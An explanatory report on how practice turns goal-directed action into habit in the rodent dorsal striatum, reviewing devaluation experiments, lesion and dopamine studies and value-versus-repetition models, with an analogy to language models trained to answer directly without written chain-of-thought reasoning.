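# How practice turns deliberation into habit in the dorsal striatum, and how written reasoning is trained into language models that answer directly

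## What is a habit, and what is a chain of thought?

In psychology, a habit is a learned response that a situation triggers and that persists for a time after its result has lost its value. In goal-directed action, by contrast, an animal or person chooses what to do based on the result it expects and what that result is worth at the moment. Much behavior starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual with repetition, and in mammals this change depends heavily on the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. Engineers now produce a change that looks similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model that used to reach an answer by writing out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, can learn through further training to answer directly.

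### Why watching is not enough

Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, gives the example of someone switching on a light. The person may want light to read by, or may reach for the switch out of habit when they walk into a dark room. The movement is the same in both cases, and so is the result as long as the switch works. The difference shows only when something changes. If the switch breaks, for example, a person acting from habit may go on flicking it for days.

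Some researchers identify habits by how quickly and easily people act, or by people's own reports of how automatic an act feels. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that many of these measures provide no clear threshold at which an action counts as a habit. A skilled person can also do something quickly and still be doing it for its result.

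The same ambiguity held up the study of animal learning for decades. The standard experiment puts a hungry rat in a small chamber where pressing a lever brings food. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that the food merely strengthens a connection between the situation and the response, so the rat becomes more likely to press the next time it is there, even if it does not know that pressing produces food. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that animals act on an expectation of the outcome. Both accounts predict that the rat will press the lever, so the argument could not go far until experimenters had a way to tell them apart.

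### Outcome devaluation

In outcome devaluation, experimenters make a reward unwanted, then see whether the action continues. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one earned by pressing a lever and the other given for free. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe the procedure in more detail. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets. After training, the experimenters removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until the rats refused it. The experimenters then returned the lever.

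Half the rats had come to dislike the food they had worked for, while the control group had come to dislike the free food. The rats that disliked the food they had earned pressed the lever less than the controls. If nausea had just made rats sluggish, both groups would have slowed down equally, because every rat had been ill and had lost its taste for one of the foods. The result held whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within a session, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced and combined that with what they had since learned about the food, even though they had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked.

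Experimenters withhold food during the test because of that last condition. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat pressing purely from habit would get a pellet that now disgusts it and soon press less, because the new experience would weaken the response. It would then look just like a rat that had thought ahead. *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, shows both patterns in the same animals. When no food came, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as rats without one, but they pressed less once pressing brought food again. Without food, a rat can rely only on what it learned before the test. However, unrewarded pressing fades in every animal, so the comparison is most informative in the first minutes.

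A single bout of illness is not always enough to make an animal work less for a food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments in which rats were made ill once after eating sucrose. These rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test, as though they had to find out that it was now unpleasant. Other experiments found an effect without the second taste, at least for actions close to the moment of eating. Experimenters therefore usually repeat the pairing until the animal refuses the food.

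### Adams's overtrained rats

In 1982 Adams used the test to study how practice changes behavior. He rewarded every lever press, and stopped training some rats after 100 rewards and others after 500. He then gave half of each group an aversion to the food and tested all the rats without delivering any. According to Nelson, the aversion reduced pressing in the rats trained with 100 rewards, but those trained with 500 pressed about as often as rats that still liked the food. When Adams let the lever deliver food again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less than their controls. The heavily trained rats had therefore learned to dislike the food, but this affected their pressing only when the lever delivered it.

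In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, Bar Or and Klavir (2021) found a version of this split in mice. The mice learned to press one of two levers depending on which tone was playing, and each lever earned a different sweet drink. After extended training, they kept pressing for a drink that had made them ill, but they licked less at its spout and checked it less often. The group with extended training had only eight mice, but the result is hard to explain as forgetting, because the mice's licking and checking changed with the drink's value while their pressing did not.

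In Adams's follow-up experiments, repetition mattered less to habit formation than one might expect, and the timing of training and familiarity with the food also had some effect. He had some rats press about as often as the 500-reward animals while earning only 100 rewards. They still responded to the aversion if they had trained over two days, but not if they had spread the same work over ten. In another experiment, he gave rats hundreds of free pellets with the lever out of reach, so that they had eaten as much as heavily trained animals but had earned far less of it. These rats also kept pressing despite the aversion.

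The way rewards are scheduled also makes a large difference to whether an action becomes a habit. Before 1981, attempts to show a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats had all failed. Perez and Dickinson note that they all used interval schedules, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster produces hardly any extra food. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. A 1983 experiment compared the two schedules directly, matching the chance of reward per press, and only the ratio-trained rats pressed less for a devalued food. Interval training seems to produce habits early, without needing hundreds of rewards.

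Long training can also fail to produce a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses they were still goal-directed, whereas rats with free access to a lever can form a habit after about 360. About half the tones brought no food. When Bouton's group made sure every tone brought some, the rats formed habits. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to a behavior once its reward is fully predictable. He also reviews evidence that a surprising reward or a new setting can make a habitual response goal-directed again.

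Several laboratories have reproduced Adams's basic result. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, a 2020 modeling study, replots one such data set, in which devaluation affected animals differently after 120 rewards than after 360. But Watson and colleagues report that the effect has been hard to repeat with ratio schedules, the kind Adams used. These results suggest that extended practice can produce habits in rats, but that no fixed amount guarantees one.

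Watson and colleagues raise a deeper worry about the test. Experimenters infer a habit when they find no difference between two groups, but they can fail to find one for other reasons. The sample may be too small, or they may have counted presses over so long a period that all the animals had given up. A rat without a habit may also press for a devalued reward because it is confused, or because the food has stopped and it is trying things out. Reduced pressing is good evidence of goal-directed action, but continued pressing is weaker evidence of habit and needs to be supported by other evidence.

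Some of that support comes from a second test, contingency degradation, in which the food stays just as attractive but no longer depends on pressing the lever. For instance, it may be delivered just as often when the rat does not press. A goal-directed rat then presses less, because pressing no longer gains it anything, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. In principle a habit should persist in both tests, though most studies use only devaluation.

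### The dorsal striatum

The striatum is the main entry point to the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures beneath the cortex that help to select and start movements. Its upper part is the dorsal striatum. In rodents, researchers divide it into an inner region, the dorsomedial striatum (DMS), and an outer region, the dorsolateral striatum (DLS). In monkeys and humans, the DMS corresponds roughly to the caudate and the DLS to the rear part of the putamen.

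According to Lipton, Gonzales and Citri (2019), in *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, the DMS gets its main cortical input from frontal areas that combine many kinds of information, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The DLS gets its main cortical input from areas that deal with touch and movement. This wiring fits the usual view that the DMS supports goal-directed action and the DLS supports habit. The effects of damage also fit this view, because rats without a working DLS tend to stay goal-directed however long they train. But the two regions are adjacent parts of one structure, and they can cooperate as well as compete.

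Both also receive dopamine, a chemical messenger that alters how strongly neurons respond and how their connections change. The dorsal striatum gets its dopamine from the substantia nigra pars compacta, a cluster of cells in the midbrain. A neighboring cluster, the ventral tegmental area, supplies the lower part of the striatum, and Lipton and colleagues describe that pathway as the main circuit for reward and reward prediction error.

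### Prediction errors, plans and stored values

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. If a rat expects one pellet and gets two, the error is positive, and if it gets none, the error is negative. If it gets exactly one, there is no error and nothing to learn. In most theories of learning since the 1970s, a larger error causes a larger change in what the animal expects, and the errors shrink as its predictions improve.

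Computer scientists have built two kinds of decision-making on this sort of learning, and habit researchers have borrowed both. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, describe one as looking forward and the other as storing value from experience. A rat at a fork in a maze, with sugar at the end of the left arm, can look forward using a model of the maze: left leads to a corridor, the corridor leads to sugar, and sugar is good. If sugar has since made the rat ill, the rat now judges sugar to be bad and turns right, even though it has never encountered the bad sugar in the maze. Planning lets the rat adapt at once, but it has to work through the steps every time.

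A rat that relies on stored values keeps only a running estimate of how much reward turning left at this fork has brought, which reward prediction errors raise or lower. The estimate is quick to consult but contains no information about sugar, so an illness suffered elsewhere cannot change it. The estimate falls only after the rat turns left again, reaches the sugar and finds it worse than expected. Such a rat would therefore behave in the devaluation test much as Adams's overtrained rats did. Researchers still dispute whether a habit is a stored value or a link from situation to response with no value attached.

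### Working out 12 × 34 on paper and in one go

Language models have a similar trade-off between working through steps and answering at once. A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. This calculation is called a forward pass. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the calculation, and a large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, but in ordinary use they stay fixed and only the text changes.

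Suppose a user asks for 12 × 34. A model using a chain of thought might write that 12 × 30 is 360, that 12 × 4 is 48, and that the two add up to 408. Each step is easy. Once the model has written 360, that number is part of the text, and every later forward pass can use it. Writing the steps also gives the model more computation, since each additional token requires another forward pass.

A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any reasoning first, so the forward pass that follows the question must produce the answer's first token. For 12 × 34, a model that writes numbers one digit at a time must start with 4. To get this right, the pass must somehow account for the partial products, 360 and 48, adding up to more than 400, since 360 alone would suggest a 3. In the usual design, a forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the one before,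 which limits how many successive steps it can take. This limit hardly matters for 12 × 34, but it may matter for a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the last.

Training can shift a model from written steps to direct answers. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model, or one mode of a model, to reproduce the outputs of another. For example, an engineer could have a model solve thousands of multiplication problems step by step, keep only the questions and final answers, and adjust the weights until the model produces the answers directly. In this report, internalization means any training that teaches a model to answer directly where it used to need a chain of thought. The step-by-step work is done during training, and each answer afterwards takes little computation.

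A model that answers 408 directly may have memorized the product, as a child memorizes a times table, or it may still multiply and add within the forward pass. The answer is the same in both cases, just as the lever press of one of Adams's rats is the same whether or not the rat still wants the pellet. Telling the two apart requires changing the problem. If the user adds that the numbers are in base eight, the right answer becomes 430, and a model that can only retrieve 408 will get it wrong.

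Psychologists define a rat's habit by what the animal fails to take into account when circumstances change, not by its speed, though a habit is quicker than planning. A language model that has internalized its reasoning, and so no longer writes out its steps, is also faster. Does internalization resemble habit formation in any other way?

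## Does control move across the dorsal striatum as training goes on?

According to the standard account, control of an action passes from the DMS to the DLS with practice. The DMS guides a new action toward its result, and the DLS triggers the action once the situation is familiar. *Acquisition of auditory discrimination mediated by different processes through two distinct circuits* (Setogawa, Okauchi and colleagues, 2025) traces this account to two sets of findings. In rodents, goal-directed action requires the DMS and habit requires the DLS. In monkeys and people learning new movements, activity shifts from the caudate and the front of the putamen toward the rear of the putamen.

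There is good evidence that the two regions do different jobs, but much less that control moves from one to the other during training, and several recent experiments count against such a shift.

### Rats without a DLS or a DMS

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, destroyed the DLS in some rats and gave others sham surgery, which leaves the region intact. All the rats then learned to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which tend to make healthy rats press from habit. Next, the experimenters gave some rats in each group an aversion to sucrose. The aversion was about equally strong in rats with and without a DLS.

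In a test without sucrose, the healthy rats pressed whether or not they had an aversion to it. The rats without a DLS pressed less if they had the aversion, so they were still goal-directed after training that normally produces a habit.

A second experiment added rats with a damaged DMS. Again, only the rats with DLS damage pressed less for the devalued sucrose, so the effect did not come from just any damage to the dorsal striatum. But this experiment could not show what the DMS does, because the training had made the healthy rats habitual too, and a rat that has lost goal-directed control looks the same as one that has formed a habit through training.

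Experimenters can see the effect of losing the DMS only if their training leaves healthy rats goal-directed. Khamassi and Humphries (2012) review such experiments in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures*. Rats with damage to the DMS ignored both devaluation and changes in whether pressing earned food, as though they had acted from habit from the start. Blocking NMDA receptors in the region, which probably stops its connections from changing, had the same effect. However, the evidence for this role is clear only for the rear part of the DMS. Rats with damage to the front part stayed goal-directed and even seemed more sensitive than healthy rats to contingency degradation.

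Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to each region removes one kind of control and spares the other. It shows that rats need the DLS to act from habit and the rear DMS to act for a result, but not that anything passes between them. Suppose that connections in both regions change from the first rewarded press. In the DMS they come to encode that the lever brings sucrose, and in the DLS they come to link the sight of the lever to pressing. If the link in the DLS grows slowly, the rat's expectation of sucrose will determine what it does at first, and the link will determine it later. Such a rat would stay goal-directed without a DLS and press from habit without a DMS, as the experimenters found, even though nothing had passed between the two regions.

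A rat without a working DMS still learns to press, and its pressing looks habitual. This counts against a strict version of transfer, in which the DLS acquires habits by copying what the DMS has already learned. If that were how habits formed, the rat's DLS would have nothing to copy and the rat should not form a habit, although surviving tissue might supply what is missing.

Yin and colleagues damaged the DLS before training, so their rats may never have formed a habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a 2026 study, separates forming a habit from carrying it out. The experimenters used a virus to give DLS neurons an artificial receptor, so that a drug injected half an hour before a test would quiet them. The DLS worked normally throughout training. Quieting it at the test suppressed habitual responding in overtrained mice and made their behavior goal-directed again.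 Control mice received the same drug without the receptor, so the drug alone does not explain the change. The mice must have kept some knowledge of what their actions produced, even while acting from habit.

Maze experiments make the DLS look less essential. A rat can find food in a T-shaped maze by always turning the same way or by heading for a particular place in the room. Researchers long treated turning as the habit-like strategy and expected it to depend on the DLS, but Khamassi and Humphries cite several experiments in which rats without a DLS turned just as often as healthy ones. In one experiment, the rats also applied the turning rule to a new task. Khamassi and Humphries conclude that researchers had misclassified the behavior. A rat may turn left because it expects food there, just as it may press a lever because it expects food, so the turn should be classified by whether it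 changes when its result does.

### Activity at the start and end of a run

Recordings from single neurons seem at first to show a habit forming in the DLS. The review *Sensory Processing in the Dorsolateral Striatum* describes two experiments in which rats ran through a T-maze and turned left or right according to a cue. Early in training, DLS neurons fired throughout the run. As the rats practiced, the neurons came to fire at the start and end of each run and fell quiet in between.

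Many researchers interpret this as a sign of chunking, in which the brain joins several movements into a unit that it can start as a whole. The start signal would set off the sequence, and the end signal would mark its completion. Rats also need the DLS to learn fixed sequences of lever presses, which supports this interpretation.

Chunking is harder to reconcile with the idea that the DLS stores a chain of links from situation to response. In such a chain, the sensations from each movement would trigger the next movement, so the DLS should be active throughout the run. Another review, *The Monitoring and Control of Task Sequences in Human and Non-Human Primates*, reports that the learned pattern leaves out the middle steps, and that the monkey striatum also becomes active at the boundaries of a movement sequence. In monkeys, the activity at the end may combine the cost of the movements with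 their benefit, which could help the animal find a more efficient sequence. If so, part of the signal concerns results, even in a well-practiced action.

Start-and-end activity also shows only that an animal has practiced something, not that it has formed a habit, and it doesn't reliably indicate that the DMS has disengaged. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* (2019), recorded from both regions as rats practiced pressing a lever. Activity in the two regions differed early in training and became more alike after extended training, when the DMS was still active. The standard account predicts that the regions should become less alike, with the DLS tracking automatic performance and the DMS disengaging.

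### Bringing goal-directed control back

Experiments on the infralimbic cortex, a small area on the inner surface of the rodent's frontal lobe, suggest that a rat with a habit can still act for the result. If control had left the DMS, the rat might have lost this ability.

In 2003, experimenters damaged the infralimbic cortex in some rats and the prelimbic cortex, just above it, in others. They then taught every rat to press two levers, each in its own chamber and each for its own food. A rat earned about 500 rewards with one lever and only 50 with the other. Before the test, the experimenters let it eat its fill of one food for an hour, which makes that food less attractive for a while. Healthy rats then pressed less for the devalued food if they had little practice with its lever, but not if they had a lot. Each healthy rat therefore had a goal-directed action in one chamber and a habit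 in the other. Rats with infralimbic damage pressed less for the devalued food in both chambers. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored the devaluation in both, even after only 50 rewards.

All three groups had learned to press the lever at the same rate of progress, though by the end some were pressing for the food and others from habit. The experimenters considered two explanations for what happens in a healthy rat when habit replaces pressing for the food. The rat may still know which food the lever brings, while the habit overrides that knowledge. Alternatively, the knowledge may fade, because a rat that presses at a steady rate no longer notices that pressing more brings more food. They thought the equal speed of learning somewhat favored the first explanation.

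Since the damage came before training, these rats might never have developed a habit. In *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, Coutureau and Killcross (2003) switched the area off after the habit had formed, and the rats became goal-directed again. This is much better evidence that goal-directed control survives, because the rats must already have known which food the lever had brought.

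Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, traced the effect to the moment of the press. They trained mice on one schedule that promotes habits and another that promotes goal-directed action. Infralimbic activity carried information about the outcomes of goal-directed presses but not habitual ones. When the researchers used light to silence the area briefly each time a habitual mouse pressed, the mice became sensitive again to changes in whether pressing produced the reward.

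A change of food can have a similar effect without any intervention in the brain. In an experiment that Bouton describes, extensively trained rats earned an unexpected food for a single session, either sucrose instead of grain or the reverse. The experimenters then devalued the original food. The surprised rats pressed less, while rats that had not been surprised kept pressing. The surprised rats had not earned the original food during the surprise session, so they must have learned earlier which food the lever normally brought, and retained that knowledge while it did not affect their pressing.

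The infralimbic cortex, though, may help to select whichever kind of control an animal has learned to use in a given setting, rather than simply turning habits on. *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, a University of Vermont thesis, reports an experiment in which the same response was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. Switching off the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed response into a habit. Selecting between the two kinds of control would still require both to be available.

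### Dopamine over ten weeks

Dopamine affects how connections in the striatum change, so many researchers expected dopamine signals to move along with control, from the lower and inner striatum upward and outward to the DLS, as a habit formed. In 2022, a team tested this in rats that practiced a sequence of actions for ten weeks. They measured dopamine release in the DLS, the DMS and the inner part of the lower striatum, and tracked which rats' behavior became habitual.

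The researchers found no shift. Each region's pattern of dopamine release stayed stable throughout training, and signals in the DLS and the lower striatum were no different in habitual rats than in the others. In the DMS, however, dopamine release increased when habitual rats began the sequence and decreased when they completed it, while the other rats showed the opposite. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the DMS, habits formed sooner.

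A separate experiment in mice, also from 2022, suggests the same thing. After training on an interval schedule, some mice kept seeking a reward even when they were punished for it. Dopamine signals in the DMS, but not the DLS, predicted which mice would do this. Changing the DMS signal showed that it helped cause the persistence. This is only indirect evidence about habit, because persisting despite punishment is different from persisting after the reward loses its value.

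Both experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that the DMS supports only goal-directed action. Dopamine there might promote habits by weakening the animal's knowledge of what its actions lead to, or it might strengthen habits more directly. The measurements do not show which.

The ten-week experiment is evidence against a regional shift in dopamine, but the DLS could still change in other ways with practice. Striatal neurons receive signals from the cortex as well as dopamine. A steady dopamine signal could strengthen links in the DLS a little with each repetition, whether it conveyed reward prediction errors or, as some researchers propose, action prediction errors, which measure how unexpected an action was in its situation. Control could then shift while the dopamine signal stayed the same.

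Dopamine signals can also change in timing without changing location. *Sequence termination cues drive habits via dopamine-mediated credit assignment*, a 2025 preprint, compares two tasks that required animals to press a lever five times. In one task, the lever's appearance marked the start of the sequence. In the other, the lever's withdrawal marked the end and signalled that a reward was coming. Only the withdrawal cue made the animals less sensitive to devaluation. In these animals, the dopamine response moved rapidly from the reward to the cue just before it, and reward prediction error signals weakened. The recordings came from the pathway to the lower striatum, where the ten-week experiment had found no difference between habitual rats and others. The two experiments used different tasks, and the cue at the end of the sequence may explain the disagreement.

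### Learning which lever goes with which tone

Setogawa and colleagues looked for a shift in control across the whole striatum by scanning the same 14 rats repeatedly as they learned. The rats heard a high or a low tone and, three seconds later, had to press the right lever for the high tone or the left lever for the low one. They improved until about day 13 and then leveled off. The scans measured how much glucose each region used, which indicates how active it was.

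Activity did move, but it started in the front of the DLS rather than in the DMS. The front of the DLS was most active on day 6, when the rats were in the middle of learning. The posterior ventrolateral striatum, which is lower down and farther back, was most active on day 10, as the rats approached their best performance. Activity in the DMS did not change during learning, but it had fallen by day 24, long after performance had leveled off.

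The researchers then damaged each region in separate groups of rats. Damage to either outer region slowed learning. Rats with a damaged DMS chose the correct lever as often as healthy rats but responded more slowly. In another experiment, the researchers used a drug to briefly silence the outer regions at three stages of training. Silencing the front DLS hurt performance in the middle stage, and silencing the posterior ventrolateral striatum hurt it in the late stage. The difference between stages was statistically clear only for the posterior region, but permanent damage to the front DLS had also done the most harm around the middle of training.

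To find out what each region contributed, the researchers looked at what the rats did when the tone changed from one trial to the next. After a correct choice, a rat that had linked each tone to a lever would switch levers and be right again. After a mistake, a rat guided by the result of its last press would also switch, but this would be wrong because the new tone made the lever it had just pressed the correct one. Damage to the front DLS made correct switches rarer and made the mistaken ones persist for longer. Damage to the posterior region reduced only the correct switches. The researchers conclude that the front DLS both strengthens responses to the tone and suppresses responses based on the last result.

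In recordings from 1,062 neurons in the front DLS, some neurons fired more strongly at the sound announcing a reward after a correct choice, and such neurons became less common as the rats learned. This complicates the view of the DLS as a habit region but doesn't show that it is goal-directed. Even on Thorndike's account, in which the animal learns nothing about the result, a response needs a reward to strengthen it, so the region would need some signal that a reward had come.

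The experiment is strong evidence that learning need not begin in the DMS. It is weaker evidence about how a goal-directed action turns into a habit, because the rats had to connect a tone with a lever from the first day and never took a devaluation test. The standard account also predicts the late fall in DMS activity, though not the order of events before it.

### Two pathways from the cortex

Habits usually take so long to form that researchers compare different animals instead of following the same one through the change. Nozomi Asaoka, Diane Pagano and Yasunori Hayashi of Kyoto University describe a faster method in *Dissociable roles of prefrontal plasticity in decision making strategy and execution* (2026). They trained male mice to act for a reward, then gave them four days of training designed to make the behavior habitual, so they could compare each mouse's brain before and after.

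In mice, one pathway affected whether a behavior became a habit, and another affected how much the mice performed it, according to Neuroscience News' *Dual Brain Circuits Drive Habit Formation*. The change to habit came with weaker connections from the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, to the retrosplenial cortex, farther back. The amount of behavior depended on a pathway from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to the central striatum. Mice with strong responses in this pathway kept up the behavior after it became habitual, while mice with weaker responses did less of it. Reversing the changes in one pathway altered either the type of control or the amount of behavior, but not both.

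The standard account barely addresses this separation. It describes a habit as the same action under new control, but Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* (2026) shows that mice given the same training ranged from maintaining their original response rate to dropping well below it. A mouse that responds less may therefore have a habit but perform it weakly, so experimenters cannot tell how habitual a mouse is from its response rate alone.

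The results also show that part of the change occurs outside the striatum, in a connection between two areas of the cortex. Weakening this connection may still affect behavior through the DMS or the DLS, but an account in which control moves from one to the other leaves out the cortical step that the researchers manipulated.

### Transfer or competition?

The main alternative to transfer is that goal-directed and habitual control develop side by side and compete, and training changes which one usually controls behavior. This account explains why rats can acquire habitual behavior with a damaged DMS, and why silencing the DLS or the infralimbic cortex can bring back goal-directed behavior before the animal has had a chance to relearn anything.

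If the two compete, a change in the DMS alone should also be able to shift control between them. In the 2025 study *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, experimenters caused inflammation in the rear DMS of rats and trained them on an interval schedule. Healthy rats developed a habit, but the treated rats continued to respond to devaluation, even though the experimenters had not targeted the DLS. Damage to the DMS makes rats look habitual, so inflammation clearly does not act like damage. The treated rats were also willing to work harder for food, so stronger motivation may have contributed to the result.

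Even if the DMS and DLS compete, the DMS may matter less as an animal gains experience with a task. In *Selective lesions of the dorsomedial striatum impair serial spatial reversal learning*, rats learned which of two positions earned a reward, and the experimenters then repeatedly swapped the correct position. Damage to the DMS made the early swaps harder but not the last one, while damage to the DLS had no such effect. However, these rats practiced changing their behavior, rather than repeating one action until it became a habit.

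One system could also pass something on to the other in a weaker sense. Khamassi and Humphries note that a planning system can train one that relies on stored values. A hungry rat presses at first because it expects food, and each press gives connections in the DLS a chance to strengthen. The DLS would then be learning from behavior that the DMS had helped produce, somewhat as a distilled model learns from another model's outputs. To an observer, this would look like a handover, but the rat would still know that pressing brings food. Rats with a damaged DMS also come to press habitually, so planning may help a habit form without being necessary for it.

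## What is stored when a habit forms?

Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they had learned to dislike, so what their brains had stored through practice did not depend on the food's current value. Researchers have three main ideas about what is stored. The brain may store a value for pressing, built up from past rewards. It may store a tendency to repeat what it has done before in the same situation, with no value attached. Or it may store a sequence of movements as a chunk and run through it without checking the result of each one.

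### A value or a tendency to repeat

The idea of a stored value comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from rewards. Call the value of pressing Q and the reward from the latest press r. After each press, the learner updates Q:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The arrow means that the right-hand side becomes the new Q. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update.

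Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed instead that habits contain no values. On their account, an animal becomes more likely to do whatever it has often done in a situation, regardless of what followed. If H is the strength of that tendency, between 0 and 1, a simple version of the rule is:

H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken

H ← H + α(0 − H) for each of the other actions

The part in brackets is now an action prediction error. It compares what the animal did, counted as 1 or 0, with how strongly the animal tended to do it. The rule doesn't include reward, so a press strengthens the tendency equally whether or not it brings sugar.

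Suppose a rat starts with Q and H at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, and earns a reward of 1 on each of thirty presses. The two rules give the same updates over these presses, so Q and H both reach about 0.96. The food then becomes unpleasant, so that each press earns a reward of −1, and the rat keeps pressing.

| Presses so far | Reward from the latest press | Q | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
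| 30 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 36 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 37 | −1 | −0.06 | 0.98 |
| 50 | −1 | −0.76 | 0.99 |

Q turns negative on the seventh unpleasant press, while H keeps rising for as long as the rat presses. A healthy rat would probably not press that long, because its goal-directed control would stop it. H would then fall too, from 0.98 to 0.34 after ten trials spent doing something else.

The standard devaluation test cannot distinguish these two accounts. The lever delivers nothing during the test, so r is zero for every rat, whether or not it dislikes the food. Q falls at the same rate in both groups, and H does not depend on the food. Under both accounts, a rat acting from habit should therefore press as much as its control. Adams's rats that disliked the food pressed less once the lever delivered it again, which a falling Q explains directly. The repetition account can explain this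 only by adding that goal-directed control made the rats stop.

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, give two reasons to prefer repetition all the same. First, many psychologists, from William James onward, have thought of habits as products of repetition, whether or not a reward followed. Second, habit and goal-directed action depend on separate brain regions, so if stored values were habits and planning were goal-directed control, those two should also depend on separate regions. But signals that fit each appear in much the same regions, including the DMS, most of which goal-directed action needs. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest that stored values are a simple kind of goal-directed control, and that habits are something else.

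A simulated animal that chooses between two actions illustrates the proposal. For the first 1,000 trials, action A brings a reward half the time and action B never does. Then the two swap. The goal-directed part of the simulation soon learns that B is better. The habit part learns only from what the animal does, whichever part selected the action, so it keeps favoring A until the animal has chosen B consistently for some time.

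### Making tea

Dezfouli and Balleine's account concerns the size of the unit the brain stores. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, illustrate it with a regular tea drinker, who puts a teabag in the pot, pours in hot water and pours the tea into a cup. With practice, these actions merge into a single action, making tea. The drinker still decides to make tea because they want some, but each step then triggers the next, and the drinker no longer weighs what each one will achieve.

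On this account, someone who no longer wants tea should not start making it, because people select the whole chunk to reach a goal. Once they have started, though, changing the result of one step should have little effect on what they do until the sequence ends. The movements should also become fast and regular. A peer review of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* lists rapid execution, an unvarying form and chunking itself among Balleine and Dezfouli's criteria for a habit.

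Adams's rats are hard to explain if a goal selects the chunk, because a rat that dislikes the pellets should not start it. The account fits better if pressing is one step in a longer routine, such as walking to the lever, pressing it and checking the food tray, which the rat starts as soon as it is in the chamber. It would also fit if the rat chose the chunk by a stored value that the illness had not changed. Both revisions add something from the other accounts.

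Evidence for chunks can often be interpreted in more than one way. Melnikoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practiced a sequence of finger movements every day on a phone app. They became faster and more regular, relied less on the cues, and carried on when the app stopped showing rewards. Melnikoff and colleagues count this as strong support for links between situation and response, but a chunk would also make people faster and more regular.

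Morris and Cushman tried to measure stored values and chunks in the same people. They adapted a task in which a first choice leads to a second situation, where the person may win a reward. Someone who repeats the first choice after a win may have stored a higher value for it, or may have selected the two steps together as a chunk. According to Melnikoff and colleagues, both processes contributed. This is evidence against any account that relies on only one of them, but the rewards in such tasks keep changing, so a lasting habit has little chance to form.

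### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

If animals learn by repetition alone, their brains need some measure of how unexpected an action was. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that behaves like such a measure. Each mouse started a trial by putting its nose into a central port, which set off a half-second burst of overlapping tones. The mouse could then get water from a port on one side if most of the tones were low, or from a port on the other side if most were high.

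When the researchers used a drug to silence the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, trained mice did much worse. Silencing the DMS did not have this effect. Mice that lost the tail before training learned more slowly and never became as accurate as healthy mice. Destroying only the tail's dopamine supply had similar effects, without slowing the mice's movements. Blocking NMDA receptors in the tail impaired learning but did not affect trained mice, which suggests that the region's connections have to change for a mouse to learn the task, but not for it to use what it has learned.

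A fluorescent sensor showed that dopamine release in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, even in an open arena with no task. Release there hardly responded to water and did not respond to the sounds. In the lower striatum, dopamine rose with rewards and dipped when an expected reward failed to arrive, consistent with a reward prediction error.

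If the dopamine signal is an action prediction error and not just a reflection of movement, it should shrink as the action becomes more predictable, as 1 − H does in the worked example (from 1 on the first press to 0.04 after thirty). The signal did shrink over training, and changes in the mice's speed and turning did not account for most of the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice for the same sound on the previous trial. The signal grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a familiar turn in an unfamiliar situation.

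The size of the reward had no detectable effect on dopamine in the tail of the striatum. The researchers sometimes tripled the water or left it out, and in other sessions they had one port always give more. Dopamine in the lower striatum changed with the reward. The tail's response is hard to reconcile with a stored value, since a value has to change when the reward does. The researchers also compared the signal with models of movement, novelty and salience, and none matched the whole pattern.

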